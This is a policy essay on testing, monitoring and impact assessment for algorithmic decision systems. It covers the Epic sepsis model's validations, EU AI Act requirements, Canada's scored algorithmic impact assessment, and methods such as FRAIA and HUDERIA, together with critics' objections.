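Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the staff do next. If a flag leads to a phone call, the office may reasonably accept six wasted calls for every fraud it finds. If a flag stops payments immediately, 980 honest claimants lose their income. Quality therefore depends on where and how the program is used, so a vendor that has tested it only in office B cannot vouch for it in office A.

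### From defining the task to withdrawing the system

Quality control is a cycle in which an organisation defines the task, checks the data, tests the system on local cases, runs a pilot, monitors the results, corrects faults and, if necessary, withdraws the system. Office A could begin by writing down what counts as fraud (including whether an honest mistake on a form does), what will happen to a claimant after a flag, and how many wrong flags it will accept for each fraud caught. It should set that ratio before it has any results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. At this stage it should also consider Coston and Kawakami's questions about whether to build a tool at all. They are wary of checklists on which a team only confirms that it has completed every step before release, because these make deployment the default.

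The staff then check where the data came from. If earlier investigators concentrated on one district, most of the known fraud will be in that district, regardless of where the undetected fraud is. The staff also have to keep test cases separate from training cases, which the Allegheny developers at first failed to do.

The test should use the office's own recent claims, with separate results for each group of claimants. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from medicine. IBM publicised agreement rates as high as 96% between its program Watson for Oncology and a panel of doctors on lung cancer. A later Korean study of colon cancer found strict agreement in 49% of cases overall, but in only about 20% among patients aged 70 or over. The studies covered different cancers, so the lower figure does not prove that IBM exaggerated. But a hospital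 with many elderly patients would have learned little from either overall figure.

A pilot can start silently, with the program scoring live claims while staff work without seeing the scores. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) recommends silent trials in the hospital that intends to use a system, because they reveal delays and missing data as well as errors. In office A, investigators would also need to examine a random sample of unflagged claims to find out how much fraud the program misses. A silent trial cannot show whether people are better off with the system, so the office also needs a comparison group, like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial in child protection. Some governments also bring in outsiders before launch, as Canada's does through peer review of its higher-impact systems.

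The office has to keep measuring after launch. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) criticise the usual practice of publishing a model card, a short document that reports a model's test results at one moment. Many products now combine several models that affect one another. Their example is Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, in which one of the classifiers depended on user feedback. Testing its parts separately would not have shown how the whole system would behave. Mehta and colleagues want developers to keep a running record of every change and of the system's performance in use.

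Monitoring gets harder once staff act on the program's output, because fraud investigations can create the same feedback loop as the police patrols that Ensign and colleagues modelled. Office A would therefore have to continue its random checks for as long as it used the program.

When monitoring reveals a fault, the office can move the threshold, retrain the model or change what staff do after a flag, and then test again. If none of this works, it should stop using the program. It helps to agree in advance on the results that would lead to withdrawal, because by the time a fault appears, people have spent money and staked their reputations on the project. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition even though a pilot, mentioned by Raji and colleagues, had a reported error rate of 100%.

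### What the AI Act requires of providers

The European Union has written most of this cycle into law. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 17 obliges providers to run a quality management system, with written procedures and assigned responsibilities for meeting those requirements.

| Step | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Define the task | Article 9: identify the risks of the intended use and decide how to manage them. Article 11: keep technical documentation. |
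| Check the data | Article 10: use relevant and sufficiently representative data that suit the setting of use. |
| Test | Article 9: test against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 13: tell deployers how accurate the system is, including for particular groups where appropriate. |
| Pilot | Article 9: testing in real-world conditions is allowed but not compulsory. |
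| Monitor | Article 12: build in automatic logs. Article 14: make human oversight possible. Article 17: have procedures for monitoring after sale. |
| Correct and withdraw | Article 14: let the people in charge override or stop the system. Article 17: have procedures for reporting serious incidents. |

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must also correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that go on learning after sale. The Act's weak point is local testing, because most of these duties fall on the provider, which may not know the rate of fraud in office A. Deployers must monitor a system in use, but the Act does not expressly require them to measure its accuracy on their own cases before they start using it.

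The articles are also vague. A provider cannot tell from the phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" whether 14% is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the request of the European Commission, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline and another in August 2025. The CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that by January 2026 the Commission was drafting guidelines in case the standards were still not ready. In its amendments to the Act, the European Union (2026) cited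 the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and it postponed the high-risk rules, until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

So far, EN 18286 is the only standard with legal effect. It covers the quality management system of Article 17 and became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a concrete framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Because the standard concerns how a company organises its work, a provider can follow it and still sell a program that is usually wrong. Standards on risk management, data and human oversight, among others, are still in development. CEN and CENELEC sent a draft on risk management to their members for comment in May 2026.

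### The Epic sepsis model, before and after outside tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software many American hospitals use, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found the AUC of 0.63 mentioned earlier, well below Epic's own figures. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, reports that at the usual alert threshold the model caught 33% of the Michigan patients with sepsis, and that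 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. At these rates, the model would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients. About 23 of those flagged would have sepsis, and another 47 patients with sepsis would go unflagged.

In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and suit doctors and nurses on the ward. It would, but staff would miss even more cases of sepsis, and the AUC would not improve because it summarises performance across all thresholds. A better explanation for the gap is that the two sides had measured different things. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic had not made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes,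 which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

The model also had a deeper validity problem. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already thought. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study that measured this effect. The model's AUC was 0.62 when the researchers counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment.

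In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed some of these criticisms and let each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. It fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests. They found no major disparities by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed from different rates of sepsis.

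The same study shows how much the model's performance depends on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. At those settings, 13% of flagged patients in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory, even though sepsis was slightly less common at Emory. In the example of the two benefits offices, only the rate of fraud differed, but here the model's error rates differed as well. Even the old version, which the researchers ran silently alongside the new one, had an AUC of 0.65 in one health system and 0.84 in another, so the poor result of 2021 was partly due to conditions specific to Michigan.

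Some weaknesses remain. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began before the model could give a reliable score, because it needs a blood count that those patients had not yet had. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives.

On the whole, this history supports quality control. Outside researchers found specific faults, the company produced a better model, and a larger test confirmed the improvement. But hospitals had used the first version for three years before the Michigan results appeared. Published evidence that a product is poor also does not force anyone to stop using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

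### Who decides what to measure

Critics object that a test measures only what its designers chose to measure. Epic's billing codes are an obvious example, but the 2026 study also made a choice when it counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Its results therefore leave out patients whose sepsis was never treated, the people an early warning could have helped most.

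The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores, because it produces a new score every 15 minutes. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, but in the same patients, only 2% to 4% of its high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that most studies of such models lack a comprehensive approach and that many researchers count by patient, which makes this model look more accurate.

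Supporters can reply that a test at least puts the choice on record, so others can change it. The Michigan team replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition, and later researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to plan treatment. Each new test revealed something the previous one had missed. An official's intuition about who is cheating leaves no such record. Yang and colleagues add two questions that would catch many bad choices. Does the information behind the model's accuracy exist when staff most need help? Has anyone checked that the model still works if conditions differ from those of the test?

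This is a good reply when outsiders can repeat the test. The hospitals had the model's scores, their own patients' records and staff who could analyse them. Someone who has just lost a benefit has none of these and depends on whoever chose the official measure. In the European Union, standards bodies make much of that choice. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission for more openness about how these bodies develop AI standards.

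Testing can show that office A will flag six honest people for every fraudster, but the office must still decide whether to accept that. Hardly anyone would hesitate to reject a system as bad as Michigan's MIDAS, so the claim that quality control avoids disputes about values holds up well there. The claim is less convincing for a system that works fairly well, such as a welfare model that Amsterdam tested at length, because people can accept every figure in the test report and still disagree about whether to use the model.

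## The case for impact assessment, and how an assessment is carried out

Supporters of impact assessment want organisations to set out in writing how a system could affect people before they launch it, and preferably before they buy it. A benefits office, for example, would describe what a stopped payment does to a family and what the office should do for people it wrongly accuses, neither of which it can learn from test results.

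The idea of impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects, such as dams and motorways, before approving them. Courts can send back a careless study. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law requires agencies to follow a procedure, not to reach a particular result, so an agency may still build a dam that harms the environment if it has properly studied the harm.

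In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a similar duty for software. A public agency would announce any decision system it planned to acquire, assess its likely effects and explain how outside researchers could examine it. The public could comment, and people who found the assessment inadequate could challenge it.

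### What an early assessment can change

Law professor Andrew Selbst identifies two purposes of impact assessments in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). They should make developers think about harm while they can still prevent it, and they should produce documents that regulators and the public can learn from.

The first purpose depends on timing. A benefits office decides what counts as fraud, and what happens to a flagged claimant, before anyone writes code. Those choices are expensive to change once the office has trained its staff around them. Timing also matters for contracts. Canadian federal departments that license proprietary decision software must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. A vendor will probably agree to this while it is competing for the sale, but has much less reason to agree afterwards. In Allegheny County, the ethical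 review came early enough for the county to withhold risk scores from investigators when the system launched.

The drawback of assessing a system before it is built is that nobody knows much about it yet. An office that has not run a pilot can only guess how many honest people the program will flag. An early assessment is therefore most useful for questioning the purpose and the plan, and someone has to repeat it when there are test results.

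The second purpose matters most in a dispute. In the SyRI case, the judges could not check the Dutch government's account of its fraud model. A published assessment could have given the residents' lawyers specific statements to challenge, such as the reasons for using the system only in problem districts.

Selbst is more hopeful that impact assessments will produce useful documentation than that they will prevent harm. Outsiders rarely know enough to assess a new system, so any rule requiring an assessment relies on the developer's cooperation, and a company that fears lawsuits or lost sales has reasons not to look hard for harm. But even a mediocre assessment can be useful to a regulator, who can compare many of them and learn how companies make decisions and what they overlook. This benefit depends on someone outside the company being able to read the assessments.

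### Canada's compulsory questionnaire

Canada's federal government has made assessment a routine duty. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that assists or replaces officials' judgment in decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. This can include simple sets of rules as well as machine learning, and tools that only advise officials. The directive binds federal institutions, not provinces or companies, and exempts systems still in a test environment. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials launched the directive in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020.

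The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that departments fill in. The 28 May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation measures. Each area has a maximum number of points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, people served, legal authority |
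| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Ability to explain its output, continued learning, use of protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Type of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, dignity, health, finances and the environment, and whether they are lasting or reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, steps against bias |
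| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted, when, and what concerns they raised |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** | |

The Secretariat recommends that a team with several kinds of expertise answer the questions. The team must consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage and should involve the department's privacy officials. It should also involve specialists in Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for studying how a policy affects different groups, for example by sex, age, disability or race.

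A department completes the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, to learn which safeguards it will need, and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the second version on the government's open-data portal, in English and French. It does not have to publish the first, so outsiders may never learn whether the early assessment changed the design.

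### How points become obligations

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If a department has at least 80% of the possible mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines much of what the department must do. The table gives the main differences between the levels in the 2023 text of the directive.

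| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation of any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
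| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, such as testing for bias, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the main differences between levels but added duties at the lowest levels. At every level, departments would have to tell people that they use an automated system, train their staff and get a senior official's approval. They would also have to record complaints and each time staff override the system, and use these records to find faults.

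Suppose a system has 90 of the published maximum of 169 risk points. That is 53.3%, which puts it at Level III. The threshold for the deduction is 61.6 mitigation points. A department with 61 points gets no deduction, so its system stays at Level III, but a department with 62 deducts 15%, which lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45.3%, and moves the system to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, that one-point difference determines whether a human must make the final decision and whether the head of the department must approve the system. The same happens at any raw score from about 86 to 100.

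Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the point that brings a department to the threshold may come from a measure far removed from the decision, such as a record of how the team fixed its data, which is no substitute for a human decision-maker. A department can also earn the deduction with no points for consultation, because the 67 points for other mitigation measures are enough to reach the threshold. In AI Now's proposal, by contrast, public comment was a central step.

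Because the points are added together, a system with the maximum combined score of 60 points for decision and impact, but none in the other areas, would score 35.5%. That would put it at Level II, where software may make the final decision. A real system with such serious effects would almost certainly get points elsewhere, for instance for using personal information, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III. The government could avoid this by letting the most serious area set the level, though more systems would then face the heaviest obligations.

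Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unconfirmed safeguard adds no points, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. This effect is likely to be largest in the first assessment, when the team knows least, so a department that plans its safeguards from that score may plan too few.

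Treasury Board officials set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They gave data a slightly higher maximum than impact, so a system that combines many personal records for a trivial purpose can outscore one that uses few records to make a grave decision. They have also changed the questionnaire repeatedly. OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019) describes about 60 questions that took at least 35 minutes to answer, and there are now 106. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the officials in charge call the questionnaire a work in progress.

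Despite its faults, a score has one practical advantage over a written opinion, in that it triggers obligations automatically. A department whose system scores 60% cannot avoid peer review by arguing that its intentions are good. It would have to change its answers, which it must publish.

### Peer review, publication and later updates

From Level II upwards, experts check the department's answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to begin with the assessment and confirm the impact level, since everything else depends on it. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. They then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security and the plans for running the system. Reviewers should normally have at least five years of relevant experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three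 months for the review. Their report separates major problems, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. At Level IV, the experts must produce at least two independent reports.

The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them if it manages the conflict of interest. The reviewers assess the department's documents but do not necessarily reproduce the system's results. The department must publish their report or a plain-language summary before launch. It may reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The guide encourages the department to publish its response but does not require it.

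Reviewers can come from elsewhere in the government. *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), covers a model that sorts work-permit applications and picks out routine ones to have their eligibility approved automatically. The reviewers were data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. According to the guide, reviews may look biased if two departments review each other's systems.

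After launch, the department must review its assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV and those that affect many people. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new and updated assessment when a department significantly modifies a system it developed or bought after April 2020.

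No score on the questionnaire prohibits a system. The score only determines how many safeguards the system needs, on the assumption that the department will use it. The head of the department could still refuse to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, could refuse to approve a Level IV system.

### A model that closes employment insurance cases

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is an example of a completed assessment. It describes a model to reduce a backlog of employment insurance cases. When new information arrives about someone's insurance, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these cases arise each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department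 can then close the cases where the model predicts no change, and officers can concentrate on the rest.

The system received 30 risk points. The department used an older questionnaire, for which the maximums appear to be 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. On that scale the system scored 23.8%, which is Level I. Its 29 mitigation points were too few for a deduction, but it did not need one to stay at Level I. Three more risk points would have put it at Level II and required a peer review.

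Of the 30 points, 18 came from questions about data and only 9 from questions about impact. The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and the stakes were not very high. It expected little or no effect on people's rights, health or finances, and thought any effect would be brief and reversible. Another assessor might have disagreed, since people who claim employment insurance have usually lost their wages.

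Critics can find much to question in the published answers. The department used the same two sentences about reducing the backlog to answer six different questions, including why the system would have little effect on people's rights, or on their dignity and privacy. It also claimed a mitigation point for keeping the information in a closed system with no connection to other systems, although it had said earlier that the system would interface with other IT systems. At Level I, no outside expert had to check the answers for such contradictions.

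In its most informative answer, which is about errors, the department reports that the model is 90% accurate on claims that need no change. This could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, in which case the figure does not show how many cases are wrongly closed. It could also mean that 90% of the claims the model marks for closure need no change, in which case up to one closed case in ten could involve a wrong payment.

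The department identifies the worst outcome as the model classing someone who is owed more money as needing no change. To guard against this, it randomly checks cases where the model predicts no change, and it offers a recalculation to anyone who asks about their file. But Level I did not require it to tell claimants that it was using an automated system, and an underpaid person who doesn't know that software has closed their case has little reason to ask. The department consulted its own lawyers and privacy office, among others, but nobody outside the federal government.

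The result fits Selbst's expectations. There is little sign that the questionnaire made the department think hard about harm, but the answers are public, so outsiders can see where its reasoning is weak. One low-risk system is not enough to show how departments behave when more is at stake, as in Canada's assessments of software that sorts visa applications.

### The European Union's fundamental rights assessment

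Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. The assessment is a written description rather than a score, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* lists its six required elements. The right-hand column below shows how office A, the benefits office with little fraud and many false alarms, might complete them if its program counted as high-risk.

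| Required element | Office A's possible answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The program scores every new claim, and caseworkers look at those it flags. |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for two years. |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | Claimants and their children, especially families without savings. |
| The specific risks of harm to them | The program will flag about 980 honest people in every 10,000 claims, and some may fall behind on rent if payments stop. |
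| How humans will oversee the system | A caseworker contacts the claimant before stopping any payment. |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Emergency payments within two days, and an appeal to staff outside the fraud unit. |

Office A can give the fourth answer only if it has already tested the program on its own claims. The last answer goes beyond what a test report covers, because emergency payments would change how false alarms affect families without changing the number of false alarms.

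The Act gives this task to deployers because lawmakers reasoned that deployers are best placed to understand how they will actually use a system, and can therefore spot risks that its developers did not foresee. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the explanatory recitals that contain this reasoning.

The duty in Article 27 covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare and housing. It applies when they use a high-risk system in any area listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for the purposes in points 5(b) and 5(c) of that annex. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe these as judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health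 insurance. Banks and insurers therefore have to carry out assessments, but an ordinary company that uses AI to choose its employees does not, even though hiring software is high-risk. The duty also excludes systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, or rely on one done by the provider. Reuse saves work, but it is hard to reconcile with the reason for involving deployers, because a provider's assessment based on office B would badly understate the share of false alarms in office A. If the deployer considers that any of the six elements has changed, it must update the information.

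Many deployers already have to write a data protection impact assessment, which European privacy law requires when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk. The current wording of Article 27 lets them copy relevant parts of that document into the assessment it requires, or refer to them. The 2026 amendments also ease the conflict between privacy and checks for bias by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of those systems could do so.

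The deployer must notify the national market surveillance authority, the body that supervises products on sale, and submit a completed template. The deployer may be exempt from this duty if the authority has urgently allowed the system onto the market for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Article 27 does not require the deployer to publish the full assessment, but public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in an EU database.

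Consultation is optional. According to the recitals, deployers "could involve" representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which a deployer must stop, and a deployer must notify the authority but does not need its permission. Office A could report that it will wrongly flag 980 people, submit the template and go ahead, unless another law prevented it. Police who want to use live facial recognition also need outside approval.

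The police rule already applies, but other deployers do not yet have to do anything. Article 27 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 with most of the other rules on high-risk systems, but the amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amending law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, only nine days before the original deadline.

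The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to supervise the Act, must develop the template as a questionnaire, with an automated tool. The wording of the questions will matter a great deal. Deployers can simply answer yes or no if asked only whether a complaints procedure exists, but without a plan they would find it much harder to say how quickly a wrongly accused claimant will be paid again. Deployers that start before the template is ready have only the six elements to work from.

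### Methods based on discussion

Three other methods leave more room for argument than these two. Janneke Gerards, Mirko Tobias Schäfer and colleagues at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. It guides a discussion among the people responsible for a project, including managers, lawyers, data specialists and experts in the policy area. They discuss why they want an algorithm, what data and kind of algorithm they will use, and how staff will act on its output. They write down their answers but don't calculate a score.

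The last part of FRAIA concerns fundamental rights. The team identifies which rights the algorithm would affect and how seriously. It then asks whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the aim justifies the intrusion. SyRI failed in court on much the same question of balance. A team that answers honestly can conclude that the government should not use the algorithm, whereas a bad answer in Canada's questionnaire only adds points to the score.

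HUDERIA is a method from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 states, for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. A team first studies the context and considers whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. It consults the people the system may affect, and judges each possible harm by its scale, scope, probability and reversibility. It then plans how to avoid or reduce the harms. Because the team considers each harm separately, it can identify a grave effect on a few people that a total score could hide.

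ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, is voluntary guidance for any public or private organisation. It mostly covers how to manage an assessment, including when to carry it out, who is responsible for it, what to document and who approves the result. It advises organisations to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses but lets each choose its own. A company could therefore follow the guidance with thresholds strict enough to rule out certain products in advance, or loose enough to rule out nothing.

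| Method | Who takes part | Form of the result | Can it end in "do not deploy"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Departmental team, with outside experts from Level II | Score and impact level | Not through the score, though whoever must approve the system can refuse |
| Article 27 | Deployer, with affected groups optional | Completed template | It sets no stopping point |
| FRAIA | Managers, lawyers, technical and policy staff | Written record of a discussion | Yes, if the intrusion is unjustified |
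| HUDERIA | Project team and affected people | Graded harms and a mitigation plan | Yes, if AI is unsuitable or the harm is unavoidable |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Whomever the organisation appoints | Written assessment on the organisation's own scale | Yes, if the organisation has set such a limit |

A discussion can address whether the purpose justifies the harm, which a score leaves out. Its outcome also depends more on who takes part. Colleagues who have spent a year on a project may find its benefits more persuasive than an outsider would, and they have no percentage score that would require them to consult an expert. In all five methods, the organisation that wants the system also carries out the assessment, and only Canada's Level IV requires final approval from someone outside the organisation.

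## The case of the sceptics

Suppose office A, the benefits office with many false alarms, has to complete the Article 27 template. One sceptic expects the manager to fill in six boxes, send them to the authority and start the program as planned. Another expects the template to take up weeks of lawyers' time and delay a program that would have caught real fraud. Both could be right, because a form can take weeks to complete and still change nothing. But sceptics who object to empty paperwork usually want stronger duties, while those who object to the burden usually want fewer.

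### How a harm becomes an "impact"

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) compare proposals for assessing algorithms with older kinds of impact assessment. They argue that an "impact" is always a measure that somebody has chosen to stand in for harm. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate how much pollution a project would add to a river. They don't measure the illness or spoiled crops that people living there may suffer. In office A, the 980 wrong flags are an impact. The harm is that some of those families can't pay the rent, but the count would be the same if they all had savings.

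Assessors need proxy measures because they can't otherwise compare thousands of individual harms. But Metcalf and colleagues expect them to favour what they can already measure, such as differences in outcomes between groups protected by American employment law. Other harms are then left out of the assessment. A measure can also wrongly suggest that something is safe. Environmental regulators, for example, once allowed levels of lead exposure that later proved harmful to children's thinking and behaviour.

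Their main example is Facebook's role in Myanmar, where critics accused the company of helping to fuel a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. In 2018 Facebook had a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, assess its effects on human rights there. The consultants followed international guidelines and listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression. Under security, they noted that accounts inciting violence might stay online. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants' report mentioned genocide only twice, both times in connection with something helpful Facebook had done or could do, and did not mention the refugee crisis at all.

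Facebook removed pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including the commander-in-chief's. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to both public pressure and the assessment, so the assessment may have done some good. But it came after the violence, and no outside body had the authority to demand more from Facebook.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that that authority makes an organisation accountable. Without it, a company that judges its own assessment can gradually decide for itself what the rules mean. It also can't show that it has found all the harms that matter, because it would need a complete list to check against and could only produce one through the assessment itself. They call this problem the assessor's regress, and propose that regulators, developers, independent researchers and the people affected agree on whether an assessment covers enough.

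The sceptics also cite Canadian critics who thought a scored yes-or-no questionnaire was a shallow form of accountability. Canada's questionnaire does allow written answers, but the department behind the employment insurance model largely repeated itself in them.

### How companies absorb a duty

Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, explains how this can happen without bad faith. He draws on Lauren Edelman's research into how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so employers appointed diversity officers and ran training courses. Their staff came to talk more about the risk of lawsuits and the business benefits of diversity than about discrimination. Eventually, judges accepted the officers and courses as evidence that an employer was obeying the law, even if the workplace was no fairer.

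Selbst thinks the same process could affect impact assessments, because a law on them has to be flexible. Legislators don't know enough about future systems to list every harm in advance, and companies will interpret whatever the law leaves open with profit and efficiency in mind. He sees early signs of this in technology companies, where ethics staff are under pressure not to reduce profits and moral questions tend to be treated as technical ones. The EU's quality management standard, which covers procedures rather than accuracy, carries a similar risk.

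He proposes writing some minimum outcomes into the law, in terms too concrete to reinterpret, and leaving companies discretion only above that minimum. An office required to consider the effects on claimants can comply by writing a reassuring paragraph. But if the law forbids the office to stop a payment before a caseworker has spoken to the claimant, an inspector can check the files.

The drawback is that companies may then do the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent, when some would otherwise have done more than the law required. Selbst cites research on pulp mills that spent heavily to reduce bad smells although no law required it. A study of the trucking industry suggested that large, well-known companies are more likely to exceed legal requirements than small firms facing fierce competition. If so, a flexible duty will work better on a famous technology company than on an obscure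 vendor of benefits software.

### The power to stop a system

Many critics of paperwork want the people affected to take part in assessments. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, makes this case. CECU objects that Article 27 covers too few deployers, sets few procedural safeguards, does not make participation compulsory and requires little openness. It wants affected people to take part before an organisation designs or buys a system, with enough authority to halt it. It describes five levels of participation: informing, consulting, involving, collaborating with and empowering people.

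Consultation alone often achieves little. American environmental law relies on a period for written comments, which Selbst says leaves no room for discussion. Community groups often lack the legal and technical knowledge to use it. He also cites a review of social impact assessment, a related practice that studies a project's effects on communities. According to the review, people see these assessments at best as a way to make small improvements, and at worst as a feeble attempt to make a project look legitimate. Repeated consultations also exhaust the people who take part.

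Giving affected people a veto raises the question of who would exercise it. A trade union, a charity and a randomly chosen panel of claimants might each decide differently about office A's program, and taxpayers have an interest in it too. Selbst finds that writers on the subject regularly list this problem without solving it. CECU suggests citizens' panels and advisory boards, and says participants should at least be able to see how their contributions affected the result. Office A could do this by publishing each objection with its reply.

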